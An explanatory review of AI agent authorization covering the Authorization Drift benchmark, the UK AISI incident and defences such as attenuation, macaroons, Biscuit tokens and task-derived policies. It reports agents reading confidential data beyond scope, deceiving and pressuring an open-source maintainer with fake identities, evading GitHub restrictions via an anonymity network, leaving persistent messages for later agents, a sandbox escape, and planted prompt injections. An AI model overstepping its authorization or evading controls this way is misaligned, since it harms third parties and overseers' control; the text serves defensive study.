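Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, avoided the need for a general oracle by marking the out-of-bounds tool calls in each test task beforehand. They define an agent's authorization boundary as

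$$B = (D, T, S, H),$$

where $D$ is the data it may access, $T$ the tools it may use, $S$ the scope of its task and $H$ how long its work may persist. For a run with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, let $\varphi(a_i, B)$ be 1 if an action crosses the boundary and 0 otherwise. The agent has drifted if $\sum_i \varphi(a_i, B) > 0$ and it crossed the boundary in pursuit of the user's goal, with no attack involved.

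The Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven domains, including cloud computing, finance and office work. Each task is meant to include a sufficient way to do the job within the agent's authorization and several tempting ways to exceed it, usually six. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a third-quarter financial report for the marketing team. One agent only reads the report and emails the summary. Another drifts beyond its authorization when it sees a reference to a board meeting about marketing budgets, reads the confidential minutes and emails the next quarter's plans along with the summary.

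Cao and colleagues evaluated 25,207 runs with 13 models. Fixed code detected drift by comparing each tool call with the marked ones, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
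| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The six most capable models, which completed at least 90% of the tasks, drifted at rates of 0.43 to 0.61, although drifting was rarely necessary to complete a task. When Cao and colleagues gave eight models four attempts each at every task, at least one attempt succeeded without drifting on 86.18% of the tasks they could analyse. Of the remaining tasks, 54 were never completed and 35 were completed only with drift. The three models with the highest drift rates also drifted consistently, doing so in about 83% to 86% of attempts on tasks where they drifted at least once.

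Across the 13 models, task success and drift rose together, with a correlation of 0.86. This doesn't show that making a model more capable makes it drift. A model that does very little, such as Llama-4-Maverick, has few chances to overstep, and the largest Qwen model drifted less than a much smaller one. Once Cao and colleagues controlled for model family and domain, success on a particular run barely predicted whether that run drifted. Differences in how companies train their models could explain much of the pattern.

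Reading too much data was the most common kind of drift, and agents tended to do it in the first half of a run. They expanded the scope of the task, or arranged to continue it beyond its end, mostly in the second half. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting data gathering early on and checking later whether the task is finished. Reorganizing the agent did not help much by itself. Splitting the work into planning and execution stages cut the drift rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% to 8%, but the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

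### How much the drift rates mean

The benchmark's tasks are designed to tempt agents. Its automatic quality check accepted a task only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs. Otherwise, a language model revised the task or a person reviewed it. The drift rates therefore show what agents do when an attractive shortcut is available, and Cao and colleagues say they do not estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. The selection may also have affected the ranking, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest drift rate, was one of the two models used in the trial runs.

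Some of the boundaries are debatable too. One user asks an agent to set up a poll for a team meeting, close it after four people have voted and report the winning time, making sure that "the follow-up feels appropriate given the team's familiarity with each other". When agents drifted on this task, they most often looked up the voters' profiles. The benchmark counts that as unauthorized use of data, but it is a reasonable way to find out how well the team members know one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent calendar invitations in the user's name, which is harder to defend. It openly listed them among its actions.

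The agent sent the invitations after a field in a tool's output recommended sending them. Cao and colleagues distinguish such cues from prompt injection because the cues contain no commands. The difference is real but narrow, since the instructions for revising tasks allowed stronger hints, including a field suggesting the next action. In both cases, an agent treats text from a tool as a reason to do something the user did not request.

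A single human auditor checked 20 randomly chosen tasks and found natural instructions and consistent environments in all of them. But only 14 had a valid compliant path by the auditor's criteria, and 14 had valid criteria for success. Twelve tasks passed every check. These flaws could make some drift look more avoidable than it was. The benchmark probably also undercounts drift, because it misses any overstep that its designers did not anticipate.

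The same model can also perform very differently in different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the highest drift rates here but was among the most restrained models in Yang and colleagues' test. That test offered a choice of tools for the same job, while Cao and colleagues gave agents opportunities to do extra work. A model may be careful about how it does a task and still do work it wasn't asked to do.

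### Newer models

The 13 models included none from OpenAI or Google, and none of the models that Anthropic released in November 2026, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Developers' own figures suggest that some recent models overreach less. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond the intended scope of a task when it is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

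This is real progress, but it does not contradict the benchmark, because a model can respect the limits of its target on a hard task and still read a few more documents than it should on an easy one. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anthropic reported that during external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which the company rated as low severity.

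Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how well a low rate of overreach in testing predicts the rate in real work.

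### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

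In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found that no real-world harm resulted, though in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents still had AISI's objective of solving the challenge, but they had acquired subsidiary goals that nobody had authorized, such as winning a stranger's approval. Checking only whether each action contributed to the objective might have let these actions through. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it for more than that. But the access itself was much broader than its purpose, and AISI had not specifically told them not to use it to deceive people.

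Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure. He contrasts it with containment failures, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's models did when they reached third-party systems during research evaluations. AISI's sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it. However, one agent used an anonymity network to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project, so the distinction is not quite so clear.

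The 10 runs do not measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, since agents in other runs overstepped despite having the instructions they needed. AISI also could not determine when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

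One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so ending the first run would not have stopped the activity it had started. AISI now requires a justification before giving agents internet access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

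## The view that permissions may only shrink when passed on

The agents in AISI's test could reach strangers because their internet access was much broader than its purpose required. One way to prevent this is to reduce a grant every time someone passes it on, and to stop any recipient from widening it again. Security researchers call this *attenuation*. It is much older than AI agents and builds on the capabilities that Hardy preferred after the Tymshare incident.

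People who hold this view assume that attackers will sometimes take over a model. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose judging a system by what an agent can do when an attacker controls everything its model writes. The system passes only if the agent cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. They argue that filters for malicious text cannot meet this standard because they catch only some attacks. A check on a narrow credential limits the agent whether or not anyone detects the attack or knows its aim. If an attacker takes over the subagent that reviews the report, the attacker can only read the draft, because the review required no other permission. The same limit applies to an agent that no attacker controls but whose goals drift.

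### Why a chain cannot exceed its root

The root of a delegation chain is the user who starts it. Let $S_0$ be the set of actions open to that user, and let $R_i$ be the role of the $i$-th agent in the chain, meaning the actions that someone has decided it may need for its part of the work. Each agent's scope is the intersection of its parent's scope with its own role:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap R_i.$$

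It follows by induction that no agent in the chain can do anything the user could not. The first agent's scope is $S_0 \cap R_1$, which is a subset of $S_0$. Now suppose that $S_{i-1} \subseteq S_0$ for some agent's parent. An intersection is never larger than either of its parts, so

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap R_i \subseteq S_{i-1} \subseteq S_0.$$

The result therefore holds for a chain of any length. An action removed at one hop cannot return at a later hop, because every later scope lies inside the reduced one.

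In the office example, the first hop is from the user to the assistant, and the second is from the assistant to the reviewing subagent. Suppose the company also uses the reviewer to check contracts, so its role includes access to the legal department's files.

| Action | User | Assistant's role | Assistant's scope | Reviewer's role | Reviewer's scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
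| Read the approved records | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Email Alice | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Email Bob | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Upload records to the hosted service | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Read the legal department's files | no | no | no | yes | no |

The assistant's role includes access to the hosted service, but this user has no right to send records there, so the assistant doesn't either. The reviewer loses access to the legal files for the same reason. If the draft contains a planted request to email Bob, the mail service refuses it whether it comes from the reviewer or the assistant.

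Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration that works this way. In it, one user may read a finance report, an administration document and a public document, out of five documents in total. When this user delegates to a summarizing agent whose role covers finance and engineering, the agent can read only the finance report and the public document. An agent whose role covers every department still cannot open personnel files for this user. The policy software grants only the permissions that every actor in the chain has, and it refuses any request that did not originate with a user.

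The proof is sound, but it applies only if agents get all their permissions through the chain and an enforcement point compares every action with $S_i$. The sets must also describe actions more precisely than the "send mail" token did.

Attenuation also allows permissions to stay the same when passed on, since it only forbids them to grow. If a developer gives every subagent a role that covers everything, the formula is still satisfied and each subagent inherits its parent's whole scope, much as it does under Claude Code's default settings. A system's protection therefore depends on how carefully someone has written the roles.

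### Credentials that any holder can narrow

If a central server computed each intersection, every handover would need a call to that server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that its holder can narrow without such a call. A macaroon contains a random identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. The service that guards the resource grants a request only if the request satisfies every caveat.

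The signature comes from a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string. Without the key, it is not feasible to produce the right string, or to work back from the string to the key. The service keeps a secret root key $K$. For a macaroon with identifier $n$ and caveats $c_1, c_2, \dots$, it computes

$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i).$$

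Each result is the key for the next step, and the macaroon carries only the last one.

Suppose the company's document store gives the assistant a macaroon with the caveat $c_1$, "approved records and the draft only". The assistant receives $n$, $c_1$ and $\sigma_1$. Before starting the reviewer, it adds $c_2$, "the draft only", and computes $\sigma_2$ with $\sigma_1$ as the key. It needs no secret other than $\sigma_1$ and doesn't have to contact the store. The reviewer gets $n$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $\sigma_2$, and could add a caveat such as "for the next ten minutes" before passing the macaroon on.

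The reviewer cannot remove $c_2$. A macaroon with only $c_1$ needs the signature $\sigma_1$, which the reviewer never received and could compute only with the root key or by running the hash backwards. If the reviewer deletes $c_2$ and submits $\sigma_2$ anyway, the store recomputes the chain from $K$, gets $\sigma_1$, and rejects the request because the signatures do not match. Adding a broad caveat such as "all documents" does not widen access, because the earlier caveats still apply. Each caveat permits a set of requests, and the macaroon permits the intersection of these sets, as in the formula for $S_i$.

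The assistant still has its original macaroon, so the restriction applies only to those who receive the narrower copy. If the assistant carelessly passes on the original, the cryptography does not enforce the added restriction.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. The document store might require fresh evidence that a particular user is logged in, or that an auditing service has approved the request. Birgisson and colleagues considered these third-party caveats their main innovation. A company could use one to ensure that the report goes out only after its approval system confirms that a person has checked it.

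Birgisson and colleagues traced chained hashes back to earlier work on operating systems, and wrote that macaroons' only real advantages over older certificate schemes were efficiency and ease of adoption. One disadvantage they named is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key.

Biscuit, a later token, removes this limitation by using public-key signatures. In its specification, a token is a series of blocks, the first of which states the holder's rights. A holder narrows the token by appending a block of further checks, signed with a key meant for a single use. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can verify the result, and changing or removing a block invalidates the signature. Blocks can also contain facts, so a holder could try to gain rights by appending one such as "this token may read file 2". To prevent this, the verifier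 by default ignores facts from appended blocks when it decides what the token permits. The Eclipse Foundation hosts the project and lists implementations in several programming languages.

A valid signature proves that nobody has removed a restriction, but the verifier can still misinterpret the restrictions. ArdurAI, a small software project that uses Biscuit, recorded that because of how it interpreted a token's blocks, a holder could append one that widened the token's scope. The project decided to make its verifier reject any such block.

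### What happens when anyone may grant anything

A system could instead let agents grant permissions under whatever rules its designers like, and check afterwards that nothing bad can result. A theorem from fifty years ago shows that no general method for this check exists.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command may check for certain rights before it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it.

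A command *leaks* a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide whether the table is safe for every set of commands and every starting table.

Their proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape, and ownership links each cell to the next. Some rights represent the symbols on the tape and others the machine's internal state. The commands simulate the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever it needs more tape. One right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can determine in general whether a machine will do that, none can determine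 in general whether the right will leak.

As Harrison and colleagues pointed out, a flexible system can still be safe, and it may be possible to prove that a particular one is. They gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command performs only one operation, though they thought such systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard that restricted case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable but probably takes exponential time to check. If deletion is forbidden, so that permissions only accumulate, safety remains undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

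Creation matters most for agents because an orchestrator creates subagents while it works. Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988) showed that safety becomes decidable, and practical to compute, under certain restrictions on which types of subject may create which others. The main restriction is that creation must not be circular. If orchestrators can create reviewers, reviewers must not be able to create orchestrators, even indirectly. A type may still create more of itself. Sandhu expected most systems of practical interest to satisfy this restriction.

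Attenuation is a simpler restriction. It guarantees that a chain never passes on a right that its root lacked, and this requires no search through future commands. The guarantee is narrower than preventing all leaks. Harrison and colleagues define a leak as a right appearing where it was absent, so giving the reviewer access to the draft is a leak. They noted that such leaks are often what a system is for. The theorem is a good reason to restrict how agents grant permissions, but Sandhu's result shows that other restrictions can also work.

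### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi implemented the idea in working software and ran attacks against it. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Their broker stands between agents and tools. Each agent first uses a cryptographic identity to prove which running program it is. When an agent delegates part of its work, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that covers only the subtask and is tied to the receiving agent's identity. The agent can't narrow this token offline, as it could a macaroon, but a thief can't use it from another program. For every tool call, the broker checks, without using a language model, that the token's signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the token, that the right program is presenting it and that the call satisfies the token's caveats.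 Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a system in which all agents share one broad credential and the model decides whether an action is acceptable. They ran 2,000 randomized delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could perform all 8,100 in every scenario with the shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a caveat or using an expired token, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to produce its output.

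The figures of 1.5 and 8,100 both follow from the set-up, so the contrast between them does not measure risk. The subagent could reach 1.5 actions because that was the average size of the subtask, and the shared credential gave access to 8,100 because that was the size of the environment. In an environment ten times as large, the ratio would have been ten times as large. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the first number not growing with the environment. That property is useful, and the test confirms that their code has it.

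The experiments provide little evidence about real work. They used no language model, and the actions were abstract pairs of tools and resources. A developer building a real system would have to translate each tool call into such a pair without losing anything important. The scenarios also defined the correct subtask in advance, so they do not show whether an orchestrator would choose the right permissions or whether a subagent could finish its job with them.

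One attack succeeded, as the researchers expected. An attacker who could present both the stolen token and the victim's program identity could use the token. The broker is therefore only as reliable as the system that identifies the programs.

### Delegation as a set of relationships

Many companies already have elaborate rules about which employees may open which files, and would rather not rewrite them for agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), from a Huawei research centre, proposes adding agents to the existing rules. It starts from relationship-based access control, in which software derives permissions from a graph of connections. For example, an employee may read a document because they are a viewer of the folder that contains it.

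They distinguish six types of delegation. Under full delegation, the agent can do anything the delegator can. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources. Conditional delegation holds only in certain circumstances, such as on the company's network, and temporal delegation expires. Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents can pass the authority on. Group delegation takes effect only if several people authorize it. Full delegation is hard to reconcile with the view that permissions should shrink when passed on, since the agent receives all of them.

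The overlay adds agents, their sessions and their delegations to the graph, and leaves the rules for humans unchanged. For a permission $r$ on an object $o$, it computes

$$\mathrm{Agents}_r(o) = \mathrm{InScope}(o) \cap \mathrm{Chain}_r(o).$$

$\mathrm{InScope}(o)$ contains the agents with an active session in the part of the organization that $o$ belongs to, such as a project. $\mathrm{Chain}_r(o)$ contains the agents connected by a valid chain of delegations to a person who has permission $r$ on $o$. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system authorizes an agent only if such a person, chain and session all exist. The software checks the graph at every request, so deleting one delegation cuts off every agent that depended on it, and no tokens need to be recalled.

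The checks are fast enough for practical use. In tests on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average time was up to 2.2 times as long as without the overlay, because some checks in the larger graphs were slow.

In Ibrahim and Li's example, a developer delegates to a planning agent, which delegates reading to DocReader and repository changes to Copilot. A document that DocReader reads contains an instruction to push the repository's contents to production. Ibrahim and Li say the system would block the push because DocReader has permission only to read.

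The proof alone does not guarantee that refusal. The developer may change the repository, a chain connects the developer to DocReader, and DocReader has a session in the right project. These facts satisfy all three requirements unless DocReader's delegation also has a condition that limits it to reading. Ibrahim and Li allow such conditions but let the policy's designer decide which scopes count as narrower than others. Their theorem shows that a chain connects each agent to a person with the permission, but not that each agent has less authority than the one before it.

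It can be hard to decide whether one permission is narrower than another. Permission to read one of two folders is narrower than permission to read both. But permission to edit a budget is neither narrower nor broader than permission to read medical files, so a system that replaces one with the other has not shrunk the permissions.

### Misuse within the scope

Attenuation, like Hardy's capabilities, does little to stop an agent from misusing permissions it properly has. For example, a hijacked assistant could send Alice the raw records instead of the reviewed summary. Dantuluri and Sundi list misuse of legitimate authority among the attacks their broker blocks, but a program that checks only tokens and caveats can block such misuse only when the token and its caveats don't allow the action.

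Defenders of the view reply that caveats can be more detailed than that. A caveat could name Alice as the only recipient and require the approval system to confirm that the attached file is the version a person reviewed. They also see attenuation as one layer of protection. Dantuluri and Sundi say it complements systems that track where data may flow.

The reply works where somebody can describe proper use in terms that software can check. It works less well for the body of an email, where an ordinary sentence may reveal a confidential figure. How much this matters depends on the agent's job. A hijacked reviewer that can only read a draft has little to misuse, but a hijacked payments agent may be able to do all the harm an attacker wants with the one permission it needs.

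### An agent at the end of two chains

The proof by induction covers a single chain, but an agent may receive permissions from several. Suppose a sales manager and a press officer use the same summarizing agent. The manager's chain lets it read customer records, and the press officer's chain lets it publish on the company's website. Neither person can do both. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scopes at the ends of the two chains, the agent can use everything in $S \cup S'$, which may exceed what either root had. It could read the customer records for the manager and publish them with the press officer's permission.

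Macaroons allow this kind of accumulation by design. Birgisson and colleagues list as one advantage of macaroons that holders "may gain authority simply by gathering macaroons". The overlay also allows it, because each action needs only one authorized person upstream. Red Hat's rule of intersecting the permissions of every actor in the chain doesn't prevent it, because the two requests arrive with separate chains and each is valid.

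A system can require the agent to name one chain for each request, which separates the permissions but not the information. Once the customer records are in the agent's context, they can influence whatever it writes next. It is more reliable to run a separate copy of the agent for each chain, with its own context and identity, so that the records never enter the context of the copy that can publish.

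This answers the objection for unrelated tasks, but it requires running more agents. It doesn't help with a task that needs both permissions, such as a public report on customer trends. For that kind of task, either somebody entitled to do both has to start the chain, or the manager and the press officer have to authorize it together, as in Ibrahim and Li's group delegation.

### An orchestrator that holds everything

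If a subagent's scope must lie inside its parent's, an orchestrator needs every permission that any of its subagents will use. The planning agent in Ibrahim and Li's example only coordinates, but it would need permission both to read documents and to change code because its subagents do those things. It also reads its subagents' results, which may contain text from outsiders. An attacker then has a good chance of reaching the agent with the most authority.

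The usual reply is to separate the right to pass on a permission from the right to use it. Let $D_i$ be the permissions that agent $i$ may pass on, and $U_i$ the ones it may use. The proof still works if $D_i$ and $U_i$ both lie within the set of permissions that agent $i$'s parent may pass on. An orchestrator can then have a large $D_i$ and an almost empty $U_i$.

Macaroons can express this. The user's mail macaroon could include one caveat that only the mail agent may present it and another that limits the recipients to Alice. The orchestrator could add restrictions and pass the macaroon on, but the mail service would refuse it if the orchestrator presented it directly. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is less flexible here, because only the agent that a token belongs to may delegate it further.

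Separating the right to grant a permission from the right to use it fails if the orchestrator can name itself as a recipient. In one of the examples from 1976, the owner of a file may grant rights to any subject, including the owner, so the right to grant is in effect the right to use. Even if the separation holds, a hijacked orchestrator can ask the mail agent to send something on its behalf, as in Ji and colleagues' smart-lock experiment. The caveat would still limit the message to Alice. Separating the two rights therefore reduces what a hijacked orchestrator can do, but much of the protection has to come from the limits on the mail agent.

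### Needs that nobody knew in advance

Someone must choose the first grant before the agent has made a plan, and often before anyone knows what the task will involve. If the user later asks the assistant to check the figures against the returns ledger, it cannot do so with a grant that covers only the approved records. No one further down the chain can add the missing permission, because holders can only narrow a grant. A developer who has seen a few tasks fail this way will be tempted to start with a very broad grant, and attenuation then protects the user only from subagents.

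Ibrahim and Li accept that nobody can list an agent's actions beforehand. They suggest limiting which resources it can use, which is easier to specify than every operation it might perform. Their planner also delegates to Copilot only if the task turns out to need a code change. Waiting keeps each subagent's permissions small, although the planner must start with every permission it may later pass on.

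When the planner lacks a permission, the request for it has to go back up the chain. Attenuation restricts what holders can do with a grant, but the user can still issue another. The assistant could ask for access to the returns ledger, and the user could start a new chain that includes it. Similarly, in ArdurAI's design, a program that wants to grant more authority must go through an issuer that holds the signing key. The same proof guarantees that no agent exceeds the new grant, but whether the grant was a good idea depends on the issuer's judgment.

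## The view that permissions should be derived from the task

Attenuation stops a grant from growing, but it doesn't determine how large the first grant should be. Other researchers would derive that grant from the user's request, so an assistant gets different permissions for drafting a report than for tidying a mailbox.

Their main argument is that the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another. In *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a test mailbox contains an email in which an employee asks the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. If the user has told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, it should forward the messages. If the user has only asked it to sort the mailbox, forwarding them is a leak. The recipient and text can be identical in both cases, so a fixed list of permissions, however detailed,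 must either block the legitimate forwarding or allow the leak.

A fixed list also can't express a limit that depends on facts the agent has yet to look up. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another bank. No scope written in advance can contain the right amount, so the user has to authorize transfers in general, even though the request is precise. The paper proposes using the request itself as the authorization, which would permit only the operations the task requires and leave no permission behind afterwards.

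### Permissions tied to the steps of a task

The idea predates language models. In *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) criticized the access models of their day as passive, because anyone who held a permission could use it any number of times, even before the work that justified it had started or after that work had finished.

Their alternative imitates a signature on a paper form. When a sales clerk signs an order, the signature allows certain things to happen for a limited time. The software equivalent is an *authorization-step*, which records who may sign, who did sign and which permissions the signature turns on. Older models describe a permission by its subject, object and action, so the set of permissions is $P \subseteq S \times O \times A$. Thomas and Sandhu add two more elements:

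$$P \subseteq S \times O \times A \times U \times AS,$$

where $U$ stands for limits on use and validity, and $AS$ for the authorization-steps.

A step is dormant until a task invokes it. If the processing succeeds, the step becomes valid and its permissions turn on. Someone can put it on hold, which suspends the permissions. It becomes invalid when someone revokes it or its permitted uses run out. In the office example, a manager's signature could turn on permission to send Alice one email, and a second email would need a new signature.

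Thomas and Sandhu expected a security officer to model each workflow beforehand. That suits sales orders, which follow the same steps every time. An AI agent receives its task as free text and works out the steps as it goes, so something has to translate the request into permissions.

*Task based authorization*, from the documentation of the authorization engine OpenFGA, leaves developers to decide which permissions a task needs but explains how to apply them. It treats the task as a principal with its own permissions. The application then checks separately that the user has access and that the task has permission, so a task with too many permissions still cannot reach anything that the user could not.

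### A policy for the report

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model do the translation. The developer first decides which information to trust. In the prototype, the trusted information included email addresses, usernames, file and folder names, and the date. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the user's request, the trusted information, the tools' documentation and some sample policies. For each tool, it states whether the agent may use the tool, sets a condition on the arguments and gives a reason in plain language.

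For the office example, such a policy might look like this, provided that the developer trusts the company directory and the list of approved records:

| Tool call | Allowed | Condition on the arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | yes | The record is on the approved list | The report draws on these records |
| Start the reviewer | yes | The draft is its only input | The user asked for a review |
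| Send an email | yes | Alice's directory address is the only recipient, and the report is the only attachment | The user asked for the report to go to Alice |
| Upload to the hosted service | no | | The assistant can draft the report locally |
| Delete a file | no | | The request does not call for it |

Fixed code checks every proposed action against the policy. If it refuses one, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. The model that writes the policy never sees the email bodies and file contents that the agent reads, so a planted request to copy Bob may fool the agent but cannot alter the third row. The policy still has a gap, because Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones and cannot tell whether the review has taken place.

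Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca by giving an agent 20 tasks involving files and email and running each one five times. Without restrictions, the agent forwarded the security emails even when the user had only asked it to sort the mailbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This demonstrates the main argument well, but the test used a single planted message and gives no attack success rate.

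One of the paper's sample policies also shows how a derived rule can go wrong. The user had asked the agent to answer urgent work emails. The reason given for the rule was that the recipient had to be on the work email list, but the rule accepted any address at the company's domain. A person who read only the reason would have approved a broader permission than they thought. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that each rule matches its reason.

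### Rules that change during the work

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a policy. The system in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles these by revising the policy as the agent learns more.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes also allowing tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

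The second and fourth steps are hard to tell apart, since in both a text that the agent has read leads to a request for more permissions. Progent doesn't try to distinguish them by their content. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A change from $P$ to $P'$ is a *narrowing* if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and otherwise an *expansion*. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a tool call that $P'$ allows and $P$ does not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval. Between approvals, the policies therefore satisfy

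$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

This is attenuation applied over time instead of along a delegation chain. It also settles how to compare permissions of different kinds, which Ibrahim and Li left to the policy's designer. If a change swaps one permission for another, Progent treats it as an expansion because the new policy allows a call that the old one did not.

A model writes and revises the policy. Fixed code compares the versions, checks each call and its arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

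Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. The initial policy, with no later changes, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

These runs approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well the model wrote policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them. GPT-4o wrote policies impressively well for a model from 2024. The AgentDojo test also let every task use non-sensitive tools that only read information, so it provides little evidence about agents that read more than they need, the most common kind of drift that Cao and colleagues found.

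### Policies written before the request

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, object to having a model write rules while the user waits. They had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero, and the policies' average similarity was only about 0.76. The policies were more alike in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). These scores don't show how many policies were wrong, since two different policies can both be acceptable. But a developer who has checked one policy cannot assume the next will be the same.

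CSAgent prepares the policies while developers are building an application. A model reads the documentation or source code, predicts why a user might want each function, and writes rules for each intent. For example, a user might delete files to clear out temporary ones, and the rules for that intent require the file to be in a temporary folder and old enough. If the intent is to remove a particular file, the user must have mentioned it explicitly and it must not be critical to the system. Developers can correct these rules once for all users.

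When a request arrives, a second model picks the matching intents from the prepared list and extracts details such as the recipient. Fixed code then finds the policy for the function and intent and checks its rules before the agent acts. One rule for writing and sending a new email requires the user to have explicitly provided the recipient. That would let the report go to Alice and not to Bob. It might also block a request to send the report to "our contact at the partner", because the user didn't name the recipient.

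On AgentDojo, CSAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.18% to 1.97%. The attacks that still succeeded were all in the travel tasks. For two other benchmarks, Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that did not match them. CSAgent allowed 0.11% of these actions on AgentBench, which uses text commands, and 1.21% on AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps. These mismatched actions may be easier to reject than a real attack, which can resemble the user's task.

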